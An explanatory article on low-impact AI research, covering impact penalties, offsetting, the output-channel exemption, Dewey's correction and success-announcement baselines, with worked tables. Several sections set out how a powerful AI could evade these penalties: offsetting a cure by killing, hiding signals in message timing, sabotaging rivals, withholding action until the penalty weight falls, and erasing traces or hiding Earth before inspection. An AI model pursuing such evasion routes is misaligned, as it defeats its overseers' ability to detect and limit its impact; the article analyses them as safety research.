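# Impact Measures That Suppose an AI's Goal Was Achieved by Some Other Cause

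## Why an impact penalty counts the task itself as impact

An impact measure is a number representing how much an AI changes the world. Designers subtract it from the score the AI earns for doing its task. The aim is to stop powerful systems from meeting simple goals in harmful ways. A weak program with the goal of filtering spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet. A very powerful system with the goal of curing a patient's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Designers can try to forbid such outcomes one by one, but more powerful systems need longer lists of prohibitions. The low-impact approach instead penalises all large changes, good or bad, in the hope that "change little" is easier to define than "do no harm".

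Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched the approach in a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, then gave it a general form. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility function for the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a number that sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. The function u is meant to have an upper bound that the AI can approach fairly easily. For example, the factory AI in Armstrong's post gains utility for each paperclip up to a thousand and none after that.

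The bound on u matters because the AI can always do nothing, at almost no penalty. If u runs from 0 to 1, doing nothing scores at least about 0, so the AI will never choose a plan for which μR is greater than 1. Without the bound, enough paperclips would outweigh any amount of damage. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* made this point in reply to another, who expected a penalised AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back to its undisturbed course. The reply holds only if μR is at least 1 for such a project and much less for some useful action, which depends on how the designers define R.

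R measures change against a baseline world. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never starts. To make that physically possible, they send the signal that starts the AI along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The designers can make X almost certain, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is. But the probability of ¬X must stay above zero, since otherwise "the probability of a flood given ¬X" would have no standard meaning.

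People who found the AI off would probably try again to turn it on, so the ¬X world would soon contain a running AI after all. Armstrong and Levinstein leave this problem to other techniques. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. Any visible difference between X and ¬X then comes from the AI's decisions rather than its mere existence.

Later work mostly uses a similar baseline, the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the two can differ because even an idle AI may influence its surroundings. Comparison with inaction is still the usual choice, according to the summary of the field in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

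The two worlds cannot be compared atom by atom. Every action moves particles that move other particles, and a complete description of a world either includes a running AI or does not, so one of its two probabilities is always zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining: they describe each world w by a long list of chosen variables, V_w, and treat worlds with equal values as the same. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of such variables, so varied that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Variables tied too closely to the AI itself, such as its own electricity use, have to stay off the list. The basic penalty is then

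R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

that is, the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between the probability of that combination with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The AI estimates these probabilities itself.

Using probabilities keeps R small when an AI's effects are large but chaotic. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The voter's mood changes, and Alice wins instead of Bob. Nobody could have predicted this, so the probability of Alice's victory was about the same with and without the AI.

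Taking the maximum can miss large impacts. Billions of variables produce so many combinations, or cells, that each has only a minute probability. An AI that changed every country's death rate would move probability from many cells to many others, but no single cell would change by much. The maximum mainly detects an AI that concentrates probability in a few cells. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula, and Armstrong's earlier post adds up the differences over all cells, which would count the change in death rates in full. The choice makes little difference in the example below, which has only a handful of cells.

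### Offsetting the cure

So far nothing in R distinguishes what the users asked for from what they did not. *Low impact*, an article on AI alignment in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the result with a request to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible. The cure lowers the number of deaths, which is plausibly one of the variables on the list and stays high in the ¬X world. An AI that minimises the difference therefore has a reason to cure cancer and then keep the annual number of deaths constant, which it can do by killing as many people as the cure saves. Undoing the wanted results of a task to bring the world back to the baseline is called offsetting.

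Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive is. Suppose the only variable is whether worldwide deaths fall sharply over the next ten years. With the AI off, there is a 0.02 chance that they do, for unrelated reasons. With the AI on and an honest cure that works 97 times in 100, the chance is 0.97. The AI scores u = 1 if the cure works and 0 if it doesn't.

| Plan | Expected u | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
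| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure cancer openly | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 − 0.95μ |
| Cure cancer and keep deaths constant | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Make the cure certain by any means | 1 | at most 1 | at least 1 − μ |

The third plan scores higher than the second for every positive μ, because both cure cancer equally well but only the second incurs a penalty for the lives it saves.

Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to how designers specify tasks. Designers reward the event that marks completion, here the cure, but leave out most of the consequences that made the task worth doing, because nobody can assign a value to each one except in simple cases. Those consequences earn no reward, but they incur a penalty because they differ from the baseline. Once the AI has collected its reward, its only remaining incentive is to undo them.

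Killing is the most extreme example, but Arbital notes that an AI told to paint all cars pink might also obscure people's vision so that they do not notice the change. Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point with an example that involves no malice. A system that builds a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but a general rule against large effects would also penalize the improvement in the family's life, which was the reason for building.

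A defender of coarse-graining can rightly reply that mass killing would disturb other variables. If the number of homicides is added to the list, the third plan in the table has an R of about 0.97, slightly worse than the honest cure. But the AI still gains from any subtler method that doesn't change the homicide count, and a longer list also counts more of the cure's benefit as impact. Arbital mentions consequences such as falling hospital incomes, a larger population and patients who notice that they are well.

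The designers also cannot simply exempt everything that follows from the completed task. Suppose the AI paints the cars with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves. The spread of the nanomachines follows from the painting, just as the owners' surprise does. People would accept the surprise but not the spread. A rule that exempts one and penalizes the other has to include a judgement of good and bad, which the low-impact approach was meant to avoid.

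### Lowering the weight of the penalty

One response is to make the penalty lighter. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it step by step until the AI does something useful.

This does not prevent offsetting. In the table, the plan that keeps deaths constant scores 0.95μ higher than the open cure. A smaller μ shrinks this gap but never reverses it, and at μ = 0 there is no penalty.

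If the designers have found some other way to prevent offsetting, only the other three plans remain. The safe settings of μ then lie between 0.6 and about 1.02, where the AI chooses the open cure. Above that range it does nothing. Below it, the AI makes the cure certain by any means, accepting unlimited upheaval for three extra percentage points of success. The penalty can't prevent this because it is based on a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so at that point it stops growing. (Armstrong and Levinstein say that R should have no upper bound, but their basic formula has one.)

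The safe range disappears if we add one more variable to the model, whether newspapers report that an AI has cured cancer. The probability of that report is practically zero with the AI off and 0.97 with it on. This raises the open cure's R from 0.95 to 0.97, so the lower limit for μ rises to 1 and the upper limit falls to 1. In this small model, a safe range exists only while the honest plan's R is lower than its chance of success, and that condition fails when the result could hardly have happened without the AI.

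Armstrong and Levinstein reach the same conclusion with a more general argument. People might report and discuss the fact that an AI had done something, and this alone might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, then any useful action is high-impact, so the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

Even where a safe range exists, the designers may miss it, because they do not know in advance how large μ should be or how quickly to reduce it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a million small reductions during which the AI does nothing, followed by one that takes it past the useful settings into dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size can skip the safe range in this way, and that the usual procedures for tuning such a parameter have the same defect. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of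 the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that the AI may foresee long-term effects that its overseers do not, so they could leave the safe range without noticing. The review still counted the problem as open, even for a designer who had a correct measure of impact.

In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, no value of μ works, for a different reason. An AI runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Some reactions release harmless products such as oxygen, and others release poisons. If μ is large, the AI leaves the plant idle, and if μ is small, it picks whichever reaction yields the most product for the least waste, which may be a poisonous one. The problem is that the designers measure the difference in kilograms, which do not distinguish oxygen from poison, and changing the comparison world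 would not by itself fix that.

### Supplying the result by another cause

In the cancer cure example, the problem is that the comparison world lacks the cure, so everything the cure brings about counts as a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that nobody can list in advance all the harms an AI might do, but people usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want. People can therefore choose a comparison world where the AI is off but the wanted result happens anyway, through luck, random noise or another agent. Whatever causes that result in the AI's place is a substitute cause, and this comparison world is a substitute-cause baseline.

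In the cancer example, suppose the designers compare the actual world with one in which the AI stayed off and a hospital laboratory happened to find the same cure. Deaths now fall in both worlds with about the same probability, so the open cure's R drops from 0.95 to nearly zero. The plan that keeps deaths constant, which previously had no penalty, now produces the large difference. The designers can also keep μ high, because the open cure no longer needs a large allowance for impact. Other researchers have addressed offsetting differently, with a stepwise inaction baseline that compares the outcome only with what would have happened had the AI skipped its latest action.

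What the penalty counts as impact then depends on the comparison world, which differs among the three forms of the proposal. The AI is off in all three. In the same-message form, which began with Armstrong's 2013 post *Reduced impact AI*, a random process happens to send the same message that the AI sends in the actual world. In the same-success form, people still make a success announcement, a statement defined in advance that they will make if the result they wanted occurs. In the same-goal-state form, the wanted outcome itself, such as the deflection of an asteroid heading for Earth, has come about in some other way.

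## Letting a random process send the AI's message

The same-message form began with a story in Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI*. A comet is heading for Earth, and governments have together built a laser on the moon powerful enough to vaporise the comet. They don't have enough data to aim the laser precisely, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has a crude goal, to save all humans, and is not seriously confined. Armstrong wanted a penalty under which this AI would send the coordinates, turn itself off and do nothing else.

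*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described an earlier design in which an explosion would destroy any paperclip the AI made. Armstrong later called this his "clouds of anti-matter plus bomb" scenario. The comet design removes the bomb and instead penalises the AI for leaving evidence of itself.

### Looking for traces after fifty years

Armstrong starts from the idea that a person, Mr Y, can't have changed much if a very thorough analysis of the world and the surrounding solar system, fifty years from now, found no evidence for or against his existence. Human examiners would not be good enough to judge an AI's impact this way, because the AI could hide things from them or kill them all, so Armstrong makes the examiner a hypothetical reasoner smarter than the AI.

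The AI estimates probabilities with a module that Armstrong calls P′. P is an idealised version of the same module, with almost unlimited memory and time. Nobody ever builds or runs P. The AI only has to use P′ to estimate what P would conclude, for instance how much more certain P would be about some question. It is possible to predict something about a stronger system's result without knowing the details. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong remarks that he knows little about how a game against the chess computer Deep Blue would go, except that he would lose.

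P examines a slice of the future, which Armstrong takes to be every point fifty years ahead, about a metre thick. Nothing can get from the present to a point sixty years ahead without crossing this slice. S is all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle. A little noise is added to S because in a deterministic universe P could work out the whole past from a perfect record, including whether the AI had run.

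As before, X is the event that the AI starts and ¬X the event that it stays off. B is the background knowledge about the world before that moment. To hide which event happened, Armstrong puts the AI in a private room, much like the sealed box that he and Levinstein propose. The AI can move about and has whatever tools it needs, since the room isn't meant to confine it. After an hour, the designers overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. The privacy lets the AI leave the world as it would be if the AI had never run. Armstrong also bans the AI from anthropic reasoning, which here means drawing conclusions from the fact that it exists to do the reasoning. Otherwise it could dismiss ¬X at once, because in that world it would not be there to reason.

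The penalty is the expected value of a likelihood ratio:

P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

The ratio is how many times more likely the contents of the slice are if the AI ran than if it didn't. A large ratio means the slice holds strong evidence that the AI ran, and a ratio near 1 means it holds hardly any. The AI can't know S in advance, and S depends on what the AI does, so P′ estimates the average ratio for each possible action.

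It may seem that an AI that minimises this ratio should push it below 1 by planting evidence that it never ran. For one particular future the ratio can indeed fall below 1, but the average cannot. The AI is on, so it averages over the futures that follow from X. Write p(S) for the probability of a slice with the AI on and q(S) for its probability with the AI off. Then

E[p/q] = Σ p(S) × p(S)/q(S) = 1 + Σ (p(S) − q(S))²/q(S)

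The last sum is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal everywhere. The AI therefore does best by making the two distributions of futures identical.

Suppose the slice contains a single fact, whether a certain floor tile has a crack in it. With the AI off, the chance of a crack is 1%. If the AI leaves that chance unchanged, the average ratio is exactly 1. If its activity raises the chance to 50%, the average ratio is about 25. The ratio is 1.01 if the AI raises the chance to 2%, and also 1.01 if it repairs the floor so that no crack is possible. The repair is penalized as much as the small increase in risk because P takes the AI's choice of action into account, so an unusually perfect floor is evidence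 of the AI's activity.

The average ratio also has no upper limit, unlike the basic penalty in Armstrong and Levinstein. If a future is certain with the AI on but has a one-in-a-million chance with it off, the ratio is a million.

On its own, this penalty only makes the AI imitate its own absence. Armstrong therefore adds a task utility U, bounded between 0 and 1, and a weight λ on the penalty, but λ is as hard to tune as μ.

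### Exempting what goes through the wire

The comet example shows why tuning can't solve the problem. The AI's answer would have caused the difference between a living planet and a ruined one, and that difference would be obvious to anyone who examined the slice.

Armstrong's solution is to designate one route, the output channel, through which information may affect the future without any penalty. In the comet case the channel is a wire that carries the coordinates. Call the information sent through it O. The ratio then includes O on both sides:

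P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,O,B)

In the ratio's denominator, the AI stayed off and its message arrived anyway. Armstrong imagines that when the AI is off, a hot, noisy gas drives the wire, and random fluctuations in the gas happen to produce the same coordinates. This is extremely unlikely, so a coherent message is overwhelming evidence that the AI ran. But the numerator and denominator are both already conditional on the message, so only further evidence can affect the ratio.

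In the actual world, the AI sends the coordinates, the crew fires the laser, and the comet vaporises. In the comparison world, the gas's random motion produces the same digits, and the crew takes them for the AI's answer and fires. The next fifty years are much the same in both worlds, so the ratio stays near 1. If the AI also escapes from the room and starts converting the moon into computers, nothing similar happens in the comparison world, and the ratio becomes enormous.

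This works only if the crew don't know whether the AI is on. If they could see that it was off, they would recognise the digits as noise and leave the laser alone. The comet would then strike in the comparison world, and the AI would be penalised for the rescue that the output channel was meant to exempt. The private room therefore also makes people respond to a message in the same way whether the AI or the gas sent it.

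### Dewey's correction

Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a flaw in this version of the ratio. If a coherent message came down the wire and the event X did not happen, a better explanation than the gas having typed it is that something else, perhaps a passing cosmic ray, switched the AI on and the AI typed the message. The condition "¬X and O" therefore no longer describes a world without a running AI.

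A 40-bit message is long enough for two coordinates that are each precise to about one part in a million. Random noise produces a given message of that length with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Suppose the chance of a stray switch-on is one in a billion, 10⁻⁹, and an AI started in this way would certainly send that message. The message is then about 1,100 times more likely to come from a stray AI than from noise, so a running AI is present in roughly 99.9% of the worlds where X failed and the message arrived.

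This nearly eliminates the penalty. If the actual AI sends the coordinates and then takes over the world, a stray copy would do the same, so the probability of a takeover in the comparison world is about 0.999. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.001. With these numbers, the problem appears for any message of 30 bits or more. More shielding against cosmic rays does little, because each additional bit halves the probability that noise produced the message. Even if the chance of a stray switch-on fell to 10⁻³⁰, a message of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, would bring the problem back.

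Armstrong accepted the point and replaced O in the lower half of the ratio with Õ, which stands for the same output with the added condition that the gas produced it and no other process did. The final penalty is the expected value of

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

and the AI chooses the action that maximises its expected U minus λ times this quantity. Armstrong thought the added condition was feasible because P and P′ already reason about physics, so they can tell a message typed by gas from a message typed by a machine.

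One commenter on the post doubted that Õ is strict enough. A 100-byte message has about a 1 in 10²⁴¹ chance of arising from noise, and almost any other explanation is more likely. Aliens might have steered the gas, or the AI might be in a simulation whose operators set the output. Both explanations satisfy the condition that the gas typed the message. An AI that believed one of them could hold odd views about the comparison world, such as that only its immediate surroundings are real or that whoever controls the gas would undo any damage.

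The commenter suggested specifying that no "systematic reason" lay behind the noise, but could not say how to formalise this. The other suggestion was to keep messages very short by splitting an n-bit answer into n questions with one-bit answers. Armstrong and Levinstein mention a tool that might help, though they apply it to the switch-on event rather than the message. With it, one asks what would follow if an event had happened and everything before it had stayed the same, rather than what one would believe on learning that the event happened. If the designers suppose in this way that the wire carried these digits, and leave the past unchanged, the AI does not need to explain how the digits got there. For simplicity, the paper uses ordinary conditional probability.

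### What the exemption covers

The exemption covers the message and everything that follows from it, including the destruction of the comet, the survival of humanity and whatever people do with the extra time. It also covers most of the news that an AI answered. Armstrong distinguishes the content of a message from the confirmation that the AI exists and works, but in the comet case people get that confirmation by seeing that the planet is still there and concluding that the AI saved them. In the comparison world they wrongly draw the same conclusion. Newspaper reports of the AI's success, which were enough to close the safe range for μ in the cancer example, therefore appear in both worlds.

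If people build a second AI because the first one worked, the first AI isn't penalized for that, as long as they learned of its success only through the output channel. If they might learn of it in some other way, the designers can enlarge the channel. Armstrong describes adding a camera feed of the AI at work, or even the optic nerve signals of a person watching it. The AI would send nothing through these, but what people saw there would no longer count as evidence against it. He warns that filming such an AI isn't safe.

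Any route other than the wire is a back channel, and the AI is still penalized for using one, for example by copying itself, hiring people or building machines. Armstrong describes the result as mainly an AI with no back channels for action, rather than one with reduced impact as such. The measure does not limit how much the AI changes the future through the wire.

Some useful work needs no exemption. If a constant stream of paperclips passes through the room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add a few without leaving any effect detectable fifty years later. Armstrong also considered a reduced penalty, instead of a full exemption, for effects that pass through the channel.

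### The message in the coarse-grained penalty

Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, shared the write-up with Levinstein, which carries the date 2015. There the same idea modifies the basic coarse-grained penalty. A separate system sends a random message whenever the AI stays off, so that P(O|¬X) is above zero, and the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,O) − P(V_w|¬X,O)|

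where V_w is still the list of chosen variables. The formula has plain O on both sides. A designer who used it would have to add Dewey's condition, that the random system sent the message, or the stray AI would return.

Two variables are enough to show how much the exemption changes: whether the comet hits Earth, and whether people still control the laser. With the AI off and no message sent, the comet hits and people keep control. Sending the right coordinates saves Earth 97 times in 100, because the laser sometimes fails. The AI can make Earth's survival certain by seizing the laser. It scores u = 1 if Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't.

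| Plan | Expected u | R against a world with the AI off | R with the message held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the coordinates and stop | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Send the coordinates and seize the laser | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If impact is measured against a world where the AI is off, no value of μ gives the result that people want. When μ is below 1, the AI seizes the laser, because that scores 1 − μ and sending the coordinates scores only 0.97 − 0.97μ. When μ is above 1, it sends nothing. If the message is held fixed, sending the coordinates and stopping scores 0.97 whatever μ is, while seizing the laser scores 1 − μ, so the honest plan wins for every μ above 0.03.

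Another reader of the 2013 post raised a problem with lowering the weight step by step. An AI that foresees the next reduction may refuse to act until the weight is so low that the penalty no longer restrains it. A weight that can stay high also avoids this problem. Armstrong thought a separate technique for blocking such implicit bargains could prevent it, but holding the message fixed gives designers less reason to search for the right weight.

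### Harm sent through the wire

The honest plan ranks first in the table because the table contains only one useful message. A 40-bit channel can carry about 1.1 trillion messages, and the penalty is the same for all of them, so the AI sends whichever one scores highest on its task utility. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" and state that the message can still be very dangerous.

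Commenters on *Reduced impact AI* suggested ways the AI could still cause harm. It could aim the laser so that the comet only breaks up and a fragment destroys a particular city. It could also hide a signal in its answer for some much later AI, or find a way to send a tiny robot down the wire. Armstrong replied that an AI with the goal of saving humans gains nothing by destroying a city, and that a hidden signal needs a dangerous later AI to receive it, which would be a disaster in any case. He agreed that the channel itself needs other safeguards, but claimed only that the design makes the channel the one unsafe part of the system.

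His reply about the city depends on the AI's goal being benign. One reader objected that people have argued lucidly that destroying a city would benefit humanity overall, for instance by making later political disasters less likely. This is a serious weakness for the whole approach, because Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that low impact would make even badly chosen goals safe. With the output channel, they can hope for that only outside the channel, because a badly chosen goal is as dangerous inside it as it was without the penalty.

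Another reader asked what the design offers that an ordinary sealed box doesn't. A boxed AI can also act only through the channel that people leave open. Armstrong conceded that there was little difference for now between this AI and a really well boxed one, but he thought that confining an AI through its motivations rather than external barriers might develop into something more.

A defender of the design argued that it has two advantages over a physical box. A clever AI might exploit the sound and electromagnetic waves that even a computer with no network connection gives off, whereas the penalty covers every physical route at once. And as an AI becomes more capable, a physical box becomes less effective, but the AI gets better at keeping its own impact low. These advantages apply to back channels but don't help with the person who reads the message and acts on it, whom the critic in this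 exchange regarded as the weak point of any box.

### How much the channel should carry

How much harm a message can do depends on how the designers define O. One commenter suspected that choosing the right range for O might be as hard as building a safe AI. If the range is too narrow, the AI can't send anything useful, yet it may still achieve a perfect ratio of 1 because the comet destroys the Earth along with all the evidence. If the range is too wide, the AI can pursue its goal without limit through the exempt message. For some requests, such as a design for a safe superintelligence, the commenter thought no range would be safe. Splitting a large request among several AIs might not help, since they could coordinate so that their small answers add up to a large one.

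Armstrong agreed that a general definition of O may be the key to the whole problem. In the comet example, he thought it was enough to define O as the output of a particular wire and make sure that nobody learns anything useful except through that wire.

Even with a single wire, O can be defined in more than one way. The same commenter warned that the AI could encode extra information in the control signal, for instance by varying the length of the electrical pulses. If O means everything that happens on the wire, the timing of the pulses is part of the message and adds no penalty. If O means only the digits, the comparison world contains the same digits with timings produced by the gas, so an AI that hides a second message in the timings leaves a detectable difference. The narrower definition is safer, but P has to be able to find the hidden pattern, or its effects, fifty years later.

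The safest channel carries a single bit. An AI whose only permitted influence is a yes or a no could approve or reject plans that people had already drawn up, and one participant in the discussion proposed using it this way for space exploration and nanotechnology. The participant noted that each use gives the AI one more bit, so a long history of answers could in principle add up to an escape, and that the AI might approve a dangerous plan because the plan serves the AI's own goal. The proposed remedy was to ask only questions that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. That protects people against a wrong answer, but the designers would still have to limit the number of questions.

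### Erasing the traces before anyone looks

Another objection is that P covers only the slice fifty years ahead, so a sufficiently powerful AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back.

Armstrong replied that the restoration would have to fool a reasoner more capable than the AI. The AI would need to move all materials back to where they would have been, produce the art and engineering of the missing decades, and create people with memories of a history that never happened. It would also have to deal with light that had already left Earth carrying a record of the real events. Mirrors around the solar system could catch the light, but then the AI would have to hide the mirrors. To make the trick harder, he suggested making S more precise for regions far from Earth. The commenter objected that extra noise near Earth gives the AI more freedom to change things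 there, where people live.

The commenter's best reply used the exemption. The AI could choose coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, hiding the planet from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The cloud follows from the message, so it appears in both worlds and adds no penalty. The AI would then have only the Earth to restore. Armstrong called this an interesting thought that he would have to consider. The example shows that the message and the back channels are not fully separate, since an exempt message can make it easier to hide what goes on elsewhere.

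The commenter proposed inspecting more often, with a second slice at sixty years to catch any subtle bias that survived the first. Armstrong suggested treating everything between the two dates as one thick slice. The commenter also proposed starting the inspection an hour after the switch-on, which would leave the AI no time to run amok. But Armstrong had chosen the fifty-year delay so that ordinary decay would remove every trace of what happened in the room. An earlier inspection would require destroying the room far more violently, and he wanted to avoid going back to bombs.

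Too much noise in S could hide a dangerous AI, but with too little, P could always detect that the AI ran, even if it only sat in its room and sent the coordinates. Armstrong didn't think the amount had to be exact, since fifty years would blur an hour's work in a closed room even with minimal noise, and an AI that spread across the world would be obvious even with a lot of noise. He also expected that with too little noise the AI would do nothing. One reader objected that if the ratio is very far from 1 whatever the AI does, making it slightly smaller may no longer have anything to do with reducing impact.

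Armstrong and Levinstein take up the case in which P can always detect the AI. They let P read the slice bit by bit. Let ρ be the proportion of the slice that P has read, in random order, and g^ρ the data it has read so far. With b for the background information, their penalty is

R = the smallest ρ at which E′[P(g^ρ|X,b) / P(g^ρ|¬X,b)], or the same expression with the ratio inverted, exceeds 10

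The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge. P has to read very little to find an AI that has transformed the world, because its traces are everywhere, but a great deal to find one that did almost nothing and left only a few faint traces. To exempt the message, they add O to every condition, as in the coarse-grained formula.

As printed, this R has the wrong sign for U = u − μR, because it is larger when the AI is harder to detect. Suppose the slice contains a million independent records. A quiet AI affects each one so faintly that every record P reads multiplies the expected ratio by only 1.000003. P then needs about 770,000 records to pass the threshold, so R is about 0.77. If an AI has taken over the world, P passes the threshold after one record, so R is 0.000001. Subtracting μR would penalise the quiet AI heavily and the AI that took over the world hardly at all. The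 designers would have to add μR to the score instead, or subtract μ(1 − R).

All versions of the test also rely on P′ making reasonable estimates about a reasoner far more capable than itself. A critic of the 2013 post argued that anyone who could build such a module, and make it refer correctly to physical things, would not find it much harder to build an AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. Armstrong disagreed, because such an AI needs a way to extract people's preferences, combine them and work out how they would develop, and nobody has one even in principle. By contrast, he wrote, "reduced impact requires that we solve physics and position". But the output channel brings back part of the problem of working out what people want, because somebody still has to judge which messages are safe to act on.

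### Whether the laser needs an AI

In a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned the paper's version of the laser example, in which an asteroid threatens Earth and an AI has to supply an x-coordinate. Kosoy argues that if the designers have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can put the problem to a safe system that only answers mathematical questions, and they don't need an impact penalty. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, "correct x-coordinate" is a dangerous goal, because the AI may find an unintended way of influencing the world.

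Readers of the earlier post had raised the first half of this objection. One wrote that anyone who knows the comet's path well enough to predict a collision can almost certainly aim a laser at it with ordinary equipment. Armstrong answered that the laser was an illustration, and that he would see how general the method could be made if it worked. A reply to Kosoy in *link paper on reduced impact ideas* similarly defends the asteroid as an example of how two AIs that don't coordinate can keep their impact low.

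That is a fair defence of the example, but Kosoy's dilemma applies to other tasks too. The output channel is most valuable when people can't state their problem formally, which is also when they are least able to check the answer before acting on it. The penalty doesn't help them, since it is the same for a good answer and a harmful one. In Kosoy's second case, it does protect against an AI that makes its coordinate correct by physical means, such as moving the laser or the asteroid, because that would be a back channel. But it still exempts any influence the AI has through the number itself.

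Armstrong himself was not satisfied with the exemption. In his April 2015 post *high impact from low impact*, he wrote that a special output channel "feels like cheating" and proposed dividing the coordinates between two AIs instead. His paper with Levinstein keeps the channel but adds a variant that holds fixed an announcement of success rather than the message. In that variant, going through the wire is no longer enough to exempt a message from the penalty.

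## Comparing with a world that reached the same success by luck

If the AI's messages are exempt from the impact penalty, they can do any harm without being penalised, but without the exemption any coherent message counts heavily against the AI. To avoid this problem, Armstrong and Levinstein first make coherent messages ordinary by putting something else in the box that can write one when the AI stays off. It could be a person, a weaker AI, a chatbot, a program that picks messages at random from the internet, or a whole brain emulation, which is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person would. People outside the box then get a sensible answer whether or not the AI runs, so receiving one no longer shows that it ran.

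Anyone who did this job would have to keep it secret, since talking about it would reveal that the AI was off. A footnote suggests choosing someone who is about to die or has sworn eternal silence.

A replacement writer also nearly removes the problem that Dewey found in the noisy gas, where the message was more likely to come from a stray AI than to arise by chance. Suppose the chance of a stray AI being switched on is still one in a billion, and a chatbot's advice succeeds one time in a thousand. Among the worlds where the AI's normal start failed and the advice succeeded anyway, only about one in a million contains a stray AI.

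On its own, however, this change only makes the AI imitate whatever would have acted in its place. Suppose the AI has to recommend one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector makes the recommendation if the AI stays off, giving each stock a 0.001 chance. If the AI recommends the stock it expects to do best, that stock's chance rises to 1. R is then 0.999, provided that the recommendation is one of the variables on the list. The AI can reduce R to zero only by also choosing at random, which makes its advice no better than the selector's. With a person in the box, the AI would write what that person would have written, including any mistakes.

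### Holding the announcement fixed

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore keep the replacement writer but compare only worlds in which the advice worked. In their example, people want stock market advice that will make them rich. They decide in advance that if their fortune has grown tenfold in a year's time, they will announce that "the AI's advice was good". This success announcement is A, and it takes the place of the message O in the penalty:

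R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,A) − P(V_w|¬X,A)|

In the comparison world, the replacement writer's advice happened to be lucky. People followed it, got rich and made the announcement, wrongly crediting the AI. The actual world has to resemble that one. Advice passes this test if it makes people rich through ordinary investment, but fails if it also starts a war, because lucky advice rarely does that.

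In the paper's stock example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random selector does so. A is the announcement that the recommended stock outperformed all the others. Whichever stock is going to win, the selector has a one in a thousand chance of naming it, so P(A|¬X) = 1/1000. An AI that always named the winner would raise the probability of A to 1, a thousandfold increase and the largest possible.

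To illustrate the penalty with invented numbers, suppose the AI can find a stock with a 0.9 chance of beating all the others, and could make its win certain by sabotaging the rival companies. The listed variables are which stock wins, whether the recommendation was right and whether any sabotage took place. The AI scores u = 1 if the recommended stock wins and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Chance of A | R against a world with the AI off | R with A held fixed |
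|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend at random | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend the likely winner | 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.1 |
| Recommend it and sabotage its rivals | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When impact is measured against a world with the AI off, the second plan scores highest only if μ lies between about 0.99 and 1. With A held fixed, it scores highest for any μ between about 0.11 and 9, and designers have a real chance of choosing a value in that range.

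The remaining 0.1 in the second row comes from the AI's own uncertainty. With the AI on, its chosen stock wins in every world where A happens. With the AI off, the selector's choice is independent of the market, so among the worlds where the selector happens to be right, each stock wins as often as it would have anyway. The stock the AI would have chosen wins in nine out of ten of those worlds.

The penalty is therefore harder on uncertain advice. If the AI's best candidate had only a 5% chance of winning, recommending it would still make success fifty times as likely as a random pick would. But R would be 0.95, and for any μ above about 0.05 the AI would do better to choose at random. Picking the best of a thousand stocks a year ahead may well be that hard. The designers could leave individual share prices off the list, but then the penalty would no longer cover manipulation of those prices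 by the AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI in this arrangement a "probability pump". Its users could have bought the winning stock by luck, so the AI makes an already possible world much more probable. The announcement is strong evidence that the AI ran (a factor of 900 in the table), but it adds nothing to the penalty, just as the message added nothing when the designers held it fixed.

### Why an announcement, and whether the AI can fake it

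The designers could instead have held fixed the fact of getting rich. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer an announcement because it is easier to define. To define wealth, the designers would have to deal with debts, inflation and stolen money, but they can specify an announcement as certain words from certain people by a certain date.

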